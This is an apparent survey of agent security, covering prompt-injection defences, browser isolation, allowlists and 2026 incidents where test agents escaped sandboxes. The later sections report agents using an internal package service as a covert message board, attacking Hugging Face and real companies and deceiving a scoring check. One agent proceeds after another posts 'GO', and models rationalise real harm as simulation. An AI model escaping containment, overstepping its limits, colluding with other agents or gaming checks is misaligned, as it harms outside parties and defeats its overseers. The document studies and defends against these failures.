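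The buyer could instead allow all forms that satisfy rule 6. That would keep the confidential prices out of them, but the monitor might not be able to tell a form that requests a price from one that places an order. FIDES could require a trusted recipient, but the buyer did not name any suppliers, so every address comes from the web.

The buyer might also ask the agent to keep searching until it finds a supplier that charges less than the firm pays now. The quarantined model can compare the two prices and answer yes or no. But the answer depends on a confidential price, so rule 6 blocks the next search once the planner has seen the answer. An exception for yes-or-no answers would let the task continue, but it would also leak information slowly. About twenty well-chosen answers would reveal a whole-dollar price below $1 million.

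SEAgent's rule against prompt injection could stop the original task earlier. If somebody labels the tool that writes to the spreadsheet as moderately sensitive, the agent can read suppliers' pages but cannot record what it finds. If the label is "low", the rule does not restrict writes. An administrator could solve this with a more specific policy that allows writes to the three supplier columns, because SEAgent would apply that policy first.

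### Who writes the policy

The buyer is unlikely to write seven rules for one afternoon's work, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent's task has no developer who could write them instead. If the user changes the task halfway through, the safe response is to clear the agent's context and derive a new policy, but then the agent loses what it has learned.

Administrators can write general rules that apply to every task. Shi and colleagues wrote rules that stopped every attack in ASB, but they knew which tools to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them.

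A model can also derive a policy from the user's request before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. It can then update the policy as the agent learns more, with or without a person to check the changes. Shi and colleagues tested these arrangements with GPT-4o:

| Source of the policy | Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | AgentDojo | 39.9% |
| Model, from the request alone | AgentDojo | 2.5% |
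| Model, with all updates approved automatically | AgentDojo | 1.0% |
| Model, with a careful person reviewing | AgentDojo | 0% |
| No policy | ASB | 70.3% |
| Model, with all updates approved automatically | ASB | 3.9% |
| Researchers, by hand | ASB | 0% |

The user's request alone was enough to stop most attacks. Updates improved both security and task completion, even when they were approved automatically. Most of the failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have identified these tools without knowing which ones to trust.

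The 0% for human review assumes a reviewer who never allows payments to just anyone and always rejects a malicious address. Many real users would do worse, especially once approval fatigue develops. However, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, so a reviewer would have more time for each one.

Systems that rely on labels also need someone to assign them. Ji and colleagues had people and OpenAI's o1 model label the same 80 tools, then measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity, the label that determines whether the buyer's agent may fill in the spreadsheet. For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low in sensitivity, while the people rated it moderate because it could lead users to phishing sites. Ji and colleagues recommend that a person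 check the model's labels.

SELinux policies were hard to write even for programs that do much the same thing every day, and agents make this harder because each request may need a new policy.

### Permissions that outlive their purpose

A permission that an agent needs at one point in a task can become dangerous later. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to add a timeout setting to one file and then make a related change in another. The agent needs the second file only briefly, but a typical sandbox or allowlist leaves it accessible for the whole run. If the agent later reads an injected instruction, it still has a permission it no longer needs. SEAgent's option to allow a pattern permanently carries a similar risk.

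Santos-Grueiro's monitor, Portico, works from a written contract for each task. The contract lists what the agent can use at the start, what else it may request, which events end each extra permission and what is always forbidden. When the agent requests the other file, Portico issues a handle that works only for that file and that kind of access. The handle resembles one of Hardy's capabilities, except that it expires. Once the tests pass, Portico withdraws the handle and refuses any further use of it. The tests count only if Portico started them, so the model cannot keep or regain access by claiming that an event has happened.

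In one test, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. Portico then blocked all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed them all. In six further cases, a model was told to misuse an old permission to change files, alter Git data or contact an outside server. It succeeded in none under Portico and in all six under the other version. These tests confirm that withdrawal works but do not measure how often agents misuse old permissions in practice.

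Portico also prevented some legitimate work. On a set of 37 coding tasks, agents succeeded in 87% of runs with Portico and 97% with a fixed allowlist. When Portico granted no extra permissions, the figure fell to 21%. On real Python projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with Portico and all 42 with a version that never withdrew permissions. Some contracts withdrew a permission before the agent had finished using it, and some gave the agent no way to get it back. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write, or whether two people would write the same one.

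## Agents on the open web, 2025 and 2026

An agent that works in a web browser starts with a protection that coding agents lacked, Site Isolation, which stops one site's pages from reading another's. But Site Isolation does not restrict the agent itself, which reads text from one site, keeps it in its context and may type part of it into another.

Users often want an agent to work across sites. Parker (2025) gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, warns that a compromised agent that can act on any site is "effectively a Site Isolation bypass". The danger is greatest in a browser where the user is already logged in to many sites.

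Hiding other sites' content from the agent would protect those sites but make the agent less useful. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) note that someone who asks for a summary of a page may expect it to include frames from other sites.

Agents weaken two other protections, according to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026). Websites defend against injected scripts by removing code from the text that strangers submit, but this doesn't remove a prompt injection written in ordinary prose. Browsers also assume a person is behind each action. They wait for a click before allowing certain pop-ups, ask before a site uses the camera, and show the site's address at the top of the window. These measures help little if an agent does the clicking and nobody is looking at the page.

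### How often agents carry data between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily an attacker can exploit this. In each run, an agent first did a harmless task on a page with private data, such as a bank or pharmacy account. It then did a task on another site, such as replying to a Reddit comment, where the attacker had placed an instruction to disclose the data. Most of the pages were synthetic, so the tests put no real data at risk.

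ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, disclosed the data in 99 of 150 runs. It did so in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole form, and in 12 of 30 on GitHub, where the attacker could only post text. These figures are rough because each pair of sites had only three runs.

Wang and colleagues tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser, running each pair of test conditions 100 times. With GPT-5.4 as the browser's model, hand-written injections on Reddit succeeded in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the kind of private data. When software refined the injected text over repeated attempts, the success rate was 31% to 73%. Tests with fixed attacks can therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

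The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports a successful attack on Atlas in early 2026 that stole data across sites. It also reports that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet had the conditions for the same attack, which would still require a successful prompt injection. In such browsers, the separation between sites depends on the model's resistance to prompt injection.

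Data can also leak from one site to another without an attacker. Wang and colleagues put a private page in a frame on another site's page, then asked BrowserOS to summarise everything on the page and type the summary into a text box there. It copied private data into the box every time. The request made this mistake likely, and the researchers saw no such leaks when the two pages were separate and contained no injected text.

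Their defence, SOPGuard, labels text with the origins it came from, much as FIDES labels data with its permitted readers. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard stops and asks the user if any of the text came from an origin other than that page's.

Working out O(x) is hard once the agent has summarised or combined text from several pages. SOPGuard prompts the model to identify which earlier pieces of text it used, because attaching every origin in the agent's history to everything the agent writes would cause constant false alarms. The two stronger models usually identified the right origins, but the protection depends partly on a model that has read the attacker's text.

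In the benchmark, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero, left task completion about the same and increased running time by 2% to 6%. It also asks users to approve transfers they intended, so people who often move data between sites may develop approval fatigue.

Detecting the injected text worked less well. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the malicious pages but flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the site.

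### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

In December 2025 Google published a design that limits which sites an agent can use for each task. Its Agent Origin Sets divide the permitted origins into two groups. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on pages from read-writable ones. Suppose the pump buyer gives the task to Chrome's agent:

1. The planner, the Gemini model that reads pages and chooses actions, proposes to open a supplier's website. A gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. It never receives untrusted web content, so a page cannot give it instructions directly.
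2. If the planner wrote the address itself, Chrome checks that it is a known, public one. An address made up for the occasion could contain private data.
3. Chrome gives the planner content only from permitted origins. If the supplier's page includes an advertisement from an unrelated origin, the planner does not receive it.
4. Before each action, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the buyer's goal. It receives information about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, the planner has to think again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the buyer.
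5. Chrome asks the buyer before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. The agent should also pause before purchases, messages and other consequential actions.

The check for public addresses and the list of sensitive sites are fixed rules. The critic is a model. It was partly inspired by CaMeL and, like CaMeL, relies on keeping untrusted text away from the component that makes the decision. Another model scans each page for prompt injections, though Parker acknowledges that it cannot catch them all.

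This design should keep an injected instruction on a supplier's page from sending the agent to the buyer's bank, because the bank's site is irrelevant to buying pumps. It offers less protection against a dishonest supplier, whose website is as relevant to the task as an honest supplier's, so the gating function is likely to admit it. The critic might then have to detect that a number in an otherwise reasonable enquiry is one of the firm's confidential prices.

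The first version was also simpler than the design. It tracked only the read-writable set, so the agent could presumably click and type on any site it was allowed to read. Google released the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026 as a preview for paying subscribers in the United States, according to Android Authority's *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot* (2026). In April, Bawa (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team was adjusting the protections in response to real use and had built more sets of test attacks.

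*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the system again in August. By then, Chrome's browsing history marked pages that the agent had opened in the background, and Google was selling companies controls that block certain transfers of sensitive data. Berschadski mentions the limit to relevant origins but not a separate read-only set, so it is unclear whether Chrome has added one. Google uses the success rate of its own test attacks to guide changes, but Parker does not give the rate, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much each layer contributes.

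### ceLLMate: rules on web requests

Policies that apply to a whole origin are coarse. An agent allowed to write to GitLab could comment on an issue but also delete a project. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead applies rules to individual HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website's server.

Meng and colleagues chose requests because of the semantic gap, since the same click might open an email or delete it, depending on the page. In a preliminary test, they considered blocking an agent from navigating directly to a certain site, and found that it could get there through a search engine instead. The request to the site's server is the same by either route.

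A monitor still has to identify what each request does. Inferring this from the page is risky because, as *Prismata* (2026) points out, a page's structure is mixed with content that an attacker may have written. ceLLMate instead relies on each website's developers to supply an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to actions such as "view cart" or "place order". The developers or another trusted party also write policies, such as one that allows orders up to a chosen amount.

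When a user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the policies it needs, using only the user's request and the policy descriptions. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension enforces the policies. ceLLMate can also count requests, because an agent with a $50 limit per order could otherwise place two $49 orders.

Meng and colleagues tested how well three models selected policies on 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks. The models chose exactly the right policies in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and category. Filling in details such as a price limit was harder, and on shopping tasks the models got both the policies and the details right in 81% to 97% of cases.

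Meng and colleagues tested enforcement by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent. Their scripts attempted 12 harmful actions on GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding an attacker's access key, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is a stricter test than waiting for a prompt injection to succeed, but the policy prohibited every action the scripts attempted. If the policy allows comments, ceLLMate does not stop the agent from putting a secret in one. With ceLLMate, a series of GitLab pages took 7% to 15% longer to load, which users would hardly notice next to the time the model takes.

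The pump buyer could not use ceLLMate as designed, because a request must name the websites involved and the buyer does not yet know which suppliers to name. ceLLMate grants no access for "purchase a coffee maker" but accepts "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon". Small pump manufacturers may also have little reason to write agent sitemaps.

### Why reading the web is also a way of sending

An agent that can read web pages can leak private data even if it cannot fill in forms. To read a page, the agent has to send the page's address to a server, whose owner can record it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker may get a model to request an address that contains private data. The user may see nothing, since an agent can make such a request in the background to load an image.

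A list of trusted sites is only a partial solution, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first address can miss the real destination. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them.

OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address is in an index of public pages kept by its web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations. If it is, the agent may fetch it automatically, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise the agent must try another site or get the user's approval. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that the same protection covers navigation in Atlas and both searches and navigation in Deep Research, and that it can show users the information they would be sending.

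Chrome's check for public addresses is based on similar reasoning. Both measures make Lampson's legitimate channel much harder to use, since an attacker can no longer simply have the agent write the secret into an address. They do not close it, because the agent can still leak information through its choice of which public pages to visit.

The drawback is that the agent would need the buyer's approval to open a harmless page if nobody had requested its address before, as may be the case with a supplier's search results for a particular flow rate.

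### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives users a simple test for the danger. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data

Willison notes that vendors usually respond to such attacks by closing the particular route the data took. This does little for users who connect tools from several sources, since no vendor has checked the combination. A single tool can also supply all three. For example, a GitHub tool could read strangers' public comments, open private projects and publish changes. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security.

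Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three properties, a person must supervise the agent, or its actions must be checked in some other reliable way. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changes such as deleting a file, so Meta's rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

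Meta's examples show how leaving out each property limits an agent. A research assistant that browses the whole web runs in a browser without the user's logins or private data. An internal coding agent with access to important systems reads only material from trusted authors. A travel assistant that uses both the web and private data must ask before making a booking, and it cannot open addresses it has constructed itself.

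The pump buyer's task has all three properties. The agent reads strangers' pages, the spreadsheet contains confidential prices, and every page request is a form of communication. The simplest change would be to give the agent a copy of the spreadsheet without the confidential column and let the buyer paste the results into the original. This works for the original task, but not if the agent has to look for suppliers cheaper than the current ones.

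Meta also allows an agent to switch configurations during a session. For example, it could search the web, then permanently disconnect before opening private data. An injected instruction might still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send the prices out. The agent could still damage the spreadsheet, and under a strict reading of the rule, the buyer would have to review the new rows because writing them changes state.

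The rule helps identify dangerous designs, but the properties are harder to separate in practice. Employees' private files, for example, may contain untrusted text from outsiders. Meta warns that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user approves a request without reading it, and that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes.

### Data that left through permitted routes

Two cases at Anthropic involved data leaving through connections that the rules allowed. In one, the February 2026 exercise, a pasted prompt made Claude Code send out cloud credentials. Staff later shared the prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff then added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

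In the other case, outside researchers reported a flaw in Claude Cowork. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it was going to an approved domain.

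Nothing had escaped from the virtual machine. The mistake was to treat the allowlist as a list of safe places, when approving a domain gives the agent every function available there. Anthropic had approved its own domain so that Cowork could reach the model, which also allowed uploads to any customer's account. It now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". As with Hardy's compiler, the system checked the name of the destination but not whose authority the request used.

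Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that checks requests to Anthropic's domain and accepts only those carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with somebody else's key fails. The proxy also blocks settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's once it reaches Anthropic's servers. As a result, code that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy.

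In October 2026 the security company AIR reported that agents in Vercel Sandbox could get data past the sandbox's allowlist by making an approved server contact an unapproved one. The flaw had no patch when the reporter Suzanne Smalley (2026) wrote about it in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*.

### What safer access costs the task

Developers can reduce these risks by serving stored copies of web pages, limiting the agent to a few approved destinations, or keeping passwords and keys away from it. For the last, they usually use a credential broker, a program outside the sandbox that logs in on the agent's behalf. The table compares how these measures affect the buyer's search for pumps.

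| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs the buyer | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored web pages | Live requests to suppliers' servers | Old or missing prices, and no use of forms | False or malicious text in the stored pages |
| Narrow allowlist | Contact with unapproved sites | The agent cannot find new suppliers by itself | Misuse of anything the approved sites can do |
| Credential broker | Theft of passwords and keys | Little beyond the work of setting it up | Theft of the confidential prices |

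OpenAI uses stored pages in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that browsing in this mode sends no live requests outside the company's network. The agent therefore never visits an attacker's website, so the attacker cannot learn anything from its browsing. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting when OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

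Lockdown Mode also turns off Deep Research, file downloads for analysis and ChatGPT's agent mode, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. It does not affect Codex's network access. Injected instructions in a stored page can still distort an answer, and data may still leave through connected apps. On a personal account, users can turn the mode off for a single chat. In a company workspace, an administrator assigns it and members cannot remove it, so there it works more like a mandatory control.

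OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that stored pages may be out of date, incomplete or missing, especially those that come from small specialist sites, require a login or depend on scripts. OpenAI does not promise to refresh a page by a particular time, and results may not show when it saved the copy. A stored copy of a pump manufacturer's page would probably be more reliable for the technical description than for the current price and delivery time, which the buyer wants.

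*Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer Codex setting, between using stored pages and fetching live ones, in which a server approves each address before the agent can fetch it. This could give the buyer fresher prices, but it would bring back some live requests.

A narrow allowlist suits tasks with known destinations, such as installing packages from one official source. However, OpenAI warns in its Codex documentation that an attacker may still be able to point an approved domain name to a computer on the user's private network. Codex checks for this before it connects, but the check does not eliminate the risk, so OpenAI recommends additional controls at a lower level if the attack is a concern.

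The agent could request access to each new supplier's site, and the buyer could approve each request by hand. This would let the search include new suppliers, but the buyer would have to judge unfamiliar companies from little more than their names. Approval would also let the agent use any function on the site that its tools can operate, including any contact form.

Credential brokers interfere least with the task. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine, and Chrome's password manager can sign in to a supplier's customer portal without revealing the password to the model. But once the agent is logged in, it can use the account without knowing the password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not establish which actions its holder is authorised to take. A broker also cannot hide information that the agent must read,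 such as the firm's current prices if the buyer wants them compared with new offers.

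## The containment failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had acted against outsiders during cybersecurity tests. In such a test, an agent tries to break into a program or a simulated network, and the testers measure how far it gets.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
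| Intended boundary | No direct internet access, and software packages only through an internal service | No internet access | Open internet access, but no access to AISI's other systems |
| What happened to it | Agents got past it through flaws in the package service | A configuration mistake left it open | It held |
| Time to detection | 11 days from the July breakout to the alert | About three months for the earliest case in the first report | About three days |
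| Harm | Intruders' control of parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems | Theft of credentials and data from real companies | None found |
| Main repair | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work | No internet access by default, and a check before each evaluation | Internet access only where testers can justify it, and live monitoring |

All three organisations had switched off safeguards that released models have, because they wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents had been told to attack something, so an attack alone did not show that anything had gone wrong. Some tasks also could not be solved within the rules. These unusual conditions make the cases poor evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would misbehave, but better evidence of how well the sandboxes work, since a sandbox should contain the code inside it whatever that code attempts.

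Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI case, because the victim reported the break-in first.

### OpenAI: the path through the package service

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the incident, and a longer technical report gives the details. Each agent worked in its own container, and many of the containers had no internet access. Agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service. The containers could contact Artifactory, which had internet access to download packages.

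Lampson's rule for confined programs would have required Artifactory to be confined too, or trusted not to leak. It was not confined, and it had several undiscovered flaws. Many agents also shared one Artifactory login.

There were several warnings before the breakout of 8 July, according to OpenAI:

- **8 May:** A training task depended on online documents that the agent could not open. The agent tried to get them by attacking Artifactory, and failed.
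- **12 May:** Another agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around this time an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July incidents did not know how significant this was.
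- **26 and 27 June:** Agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
- **4 to 7 July:** The agents' heavy use made Artifactory crash. OpenAI discovered the break-in, rebuilt the service, removed the shared login and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

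The alert in June was easy to misread because scanning a network is normal for an agent taking a hacking test. Responders had to work out whether the target was part of the test.

The rebuild closed the flaws that OpenAI had found, but the agents could still reach a service that had access to the internet. On 8 July they got online again through another unknown flaw. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When one tried to contact the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it then got out through Artifactory.

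Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and the agents inferred that it might hold material about their tests. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the web, and used them along with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

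Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, some of them escaped a container through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, then took control of a research cluster. Sandboxes that share a kernel have long been vulnerable to this kind of escape. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI prompted it to investigate. A day later, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its agents' involvement if they had not also acted inside its own systems.

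### Why hundreds of agents joined in

Most of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a given software flaw. It includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

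OpenAI invited two outside organisations, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had meant all the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

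The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got each answer. Much of their later work went into deceiving that check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions as the motive. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not perform the check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

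The message board changed what individual agents were willing to do. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised an action against Hugging Face as unauthorised and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO". The second agent had no authority to approve anything. The effect resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent with a similar goal. Other agents that read the board called the attack unethical and refused to join.

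Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could run the board with only the permissions they needed to install packages. This is a storage channel in Lampson's sense. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) on 1 October, points out that personal agents could use email, Slack or shared documents in the same way. Green thinks this would supply the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines.

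For the review, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the text. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the planned repairs. The account of the warnings in May and June therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's own report.

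Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the review.

### How much the test set-up mattered

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products could cut the rate of these attacks by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky tool calls, on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

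An effect of that size suggests the bare test set-up was a major cause. But changing the set-up only makes an attack less likely and doesn't limit what an attack could reach. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and at that scale a rate 100 times lower could still leave a few attackers. In July, one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others.

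### OpenAI's rules on indirect paths

OpenAI first cut its research containers off from Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from that environment. It also shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

The new rules bar high-risk work from "direct or transitive" internet access. Transitive access means reaching the internet through another machine or service, as the agents had done. High-risk agents may use only a cached web service. For other research, OpenAI can allow live pages case by case.

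OpenAI has backed up this rule with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster, so one failure should not open a path out. Technical controls are meant to stop agents and compromised services from changing their own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing every supporting service that agents can still reach.

The cached web service is a shared service with an outside connection, so the rule depends on how well OpenAI secures it. In May, agents used an earlier version to send requests that created content on Hugging Face's site. A cache that cannot pass on such requests would be safer.

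High-risk code must now also run in a virtual machine, and the quality of that machine matters. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reported in August that an ordinary one failed to contain an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills.

OpenAI has extended its monitoring too. Other models read the agents' written reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts go to staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The estimate relies on hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. In late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

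### Anthropic: an environment online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access. The review found three incidents across six runs.

All of these incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several AI developers. The agent had to find a hidden piece of information, called a flag, on another machine in a fictional network. Its instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the environment was online, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of a sandbox.

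The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag, and each model ended up attacking real systems:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into that company's database.
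- **An internal research model** broke into another company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day, so the evidence had been in its records for months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected companies it could reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

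In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, but the July search had missed the set of transcripts that included the incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as serious.

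### What the models believed

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and their instructions supported that belief. By September Anthropic had changed its view, and it now thinks that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue and were reckless about possible harm.

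When Mythos 5 was shown the results of its own tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the run, it classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the original run, it had clearly identified signs of a real system after only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also restarted the run from two early points and made it more obvious that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then mentioned more often that it might be real, but was about as likely to go ahead. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was a live public computer stopped it from publishing the package as planned. Even then, in 22% of the restarted runs it looked for a simulated place to publish.

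The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic restarted that run, the model usually continued its attack. These runs are imperfect evidence, because another model invented the results of the later tool calls, and the earlier harmful steps were already in the research model's context.

One of these experiments tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. A network block would have worked equally well at every step.

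Monitors that read a model's reasoning can repeat its errors. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the three main incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted its reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A different system, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan, which relies partly on monitors that read agents' reasoning, although they also examine agents' actions.

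In a simulated version of a test with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply outside the simulation.

### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own evaluations. It then moved its high-risk internal tests into stronger sandboxes and added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or to use unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. A search of recent internal tests found configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had let them compromise a system outside the sandbox.

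Organisations that test unreleased Claude models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic also follows itself:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and testers check this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation begins, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close supervision and without internet access.
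- Testers confirm that each task has a solution.
- The instructions state which systems and actions are in scope. They tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A monitor follows the run and stops it if the model goes out of scope.

The fourth practice removes a weakness of the earlier tests. If a model is told it has no internet access, it has a reason to treat every real website it finds as part of the simulation. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if the network block fails.

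### AISI: a sandbox that held

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, on which AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the agents could use the open internet because AISI wanted them to be able to download tools as a human attacker would. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

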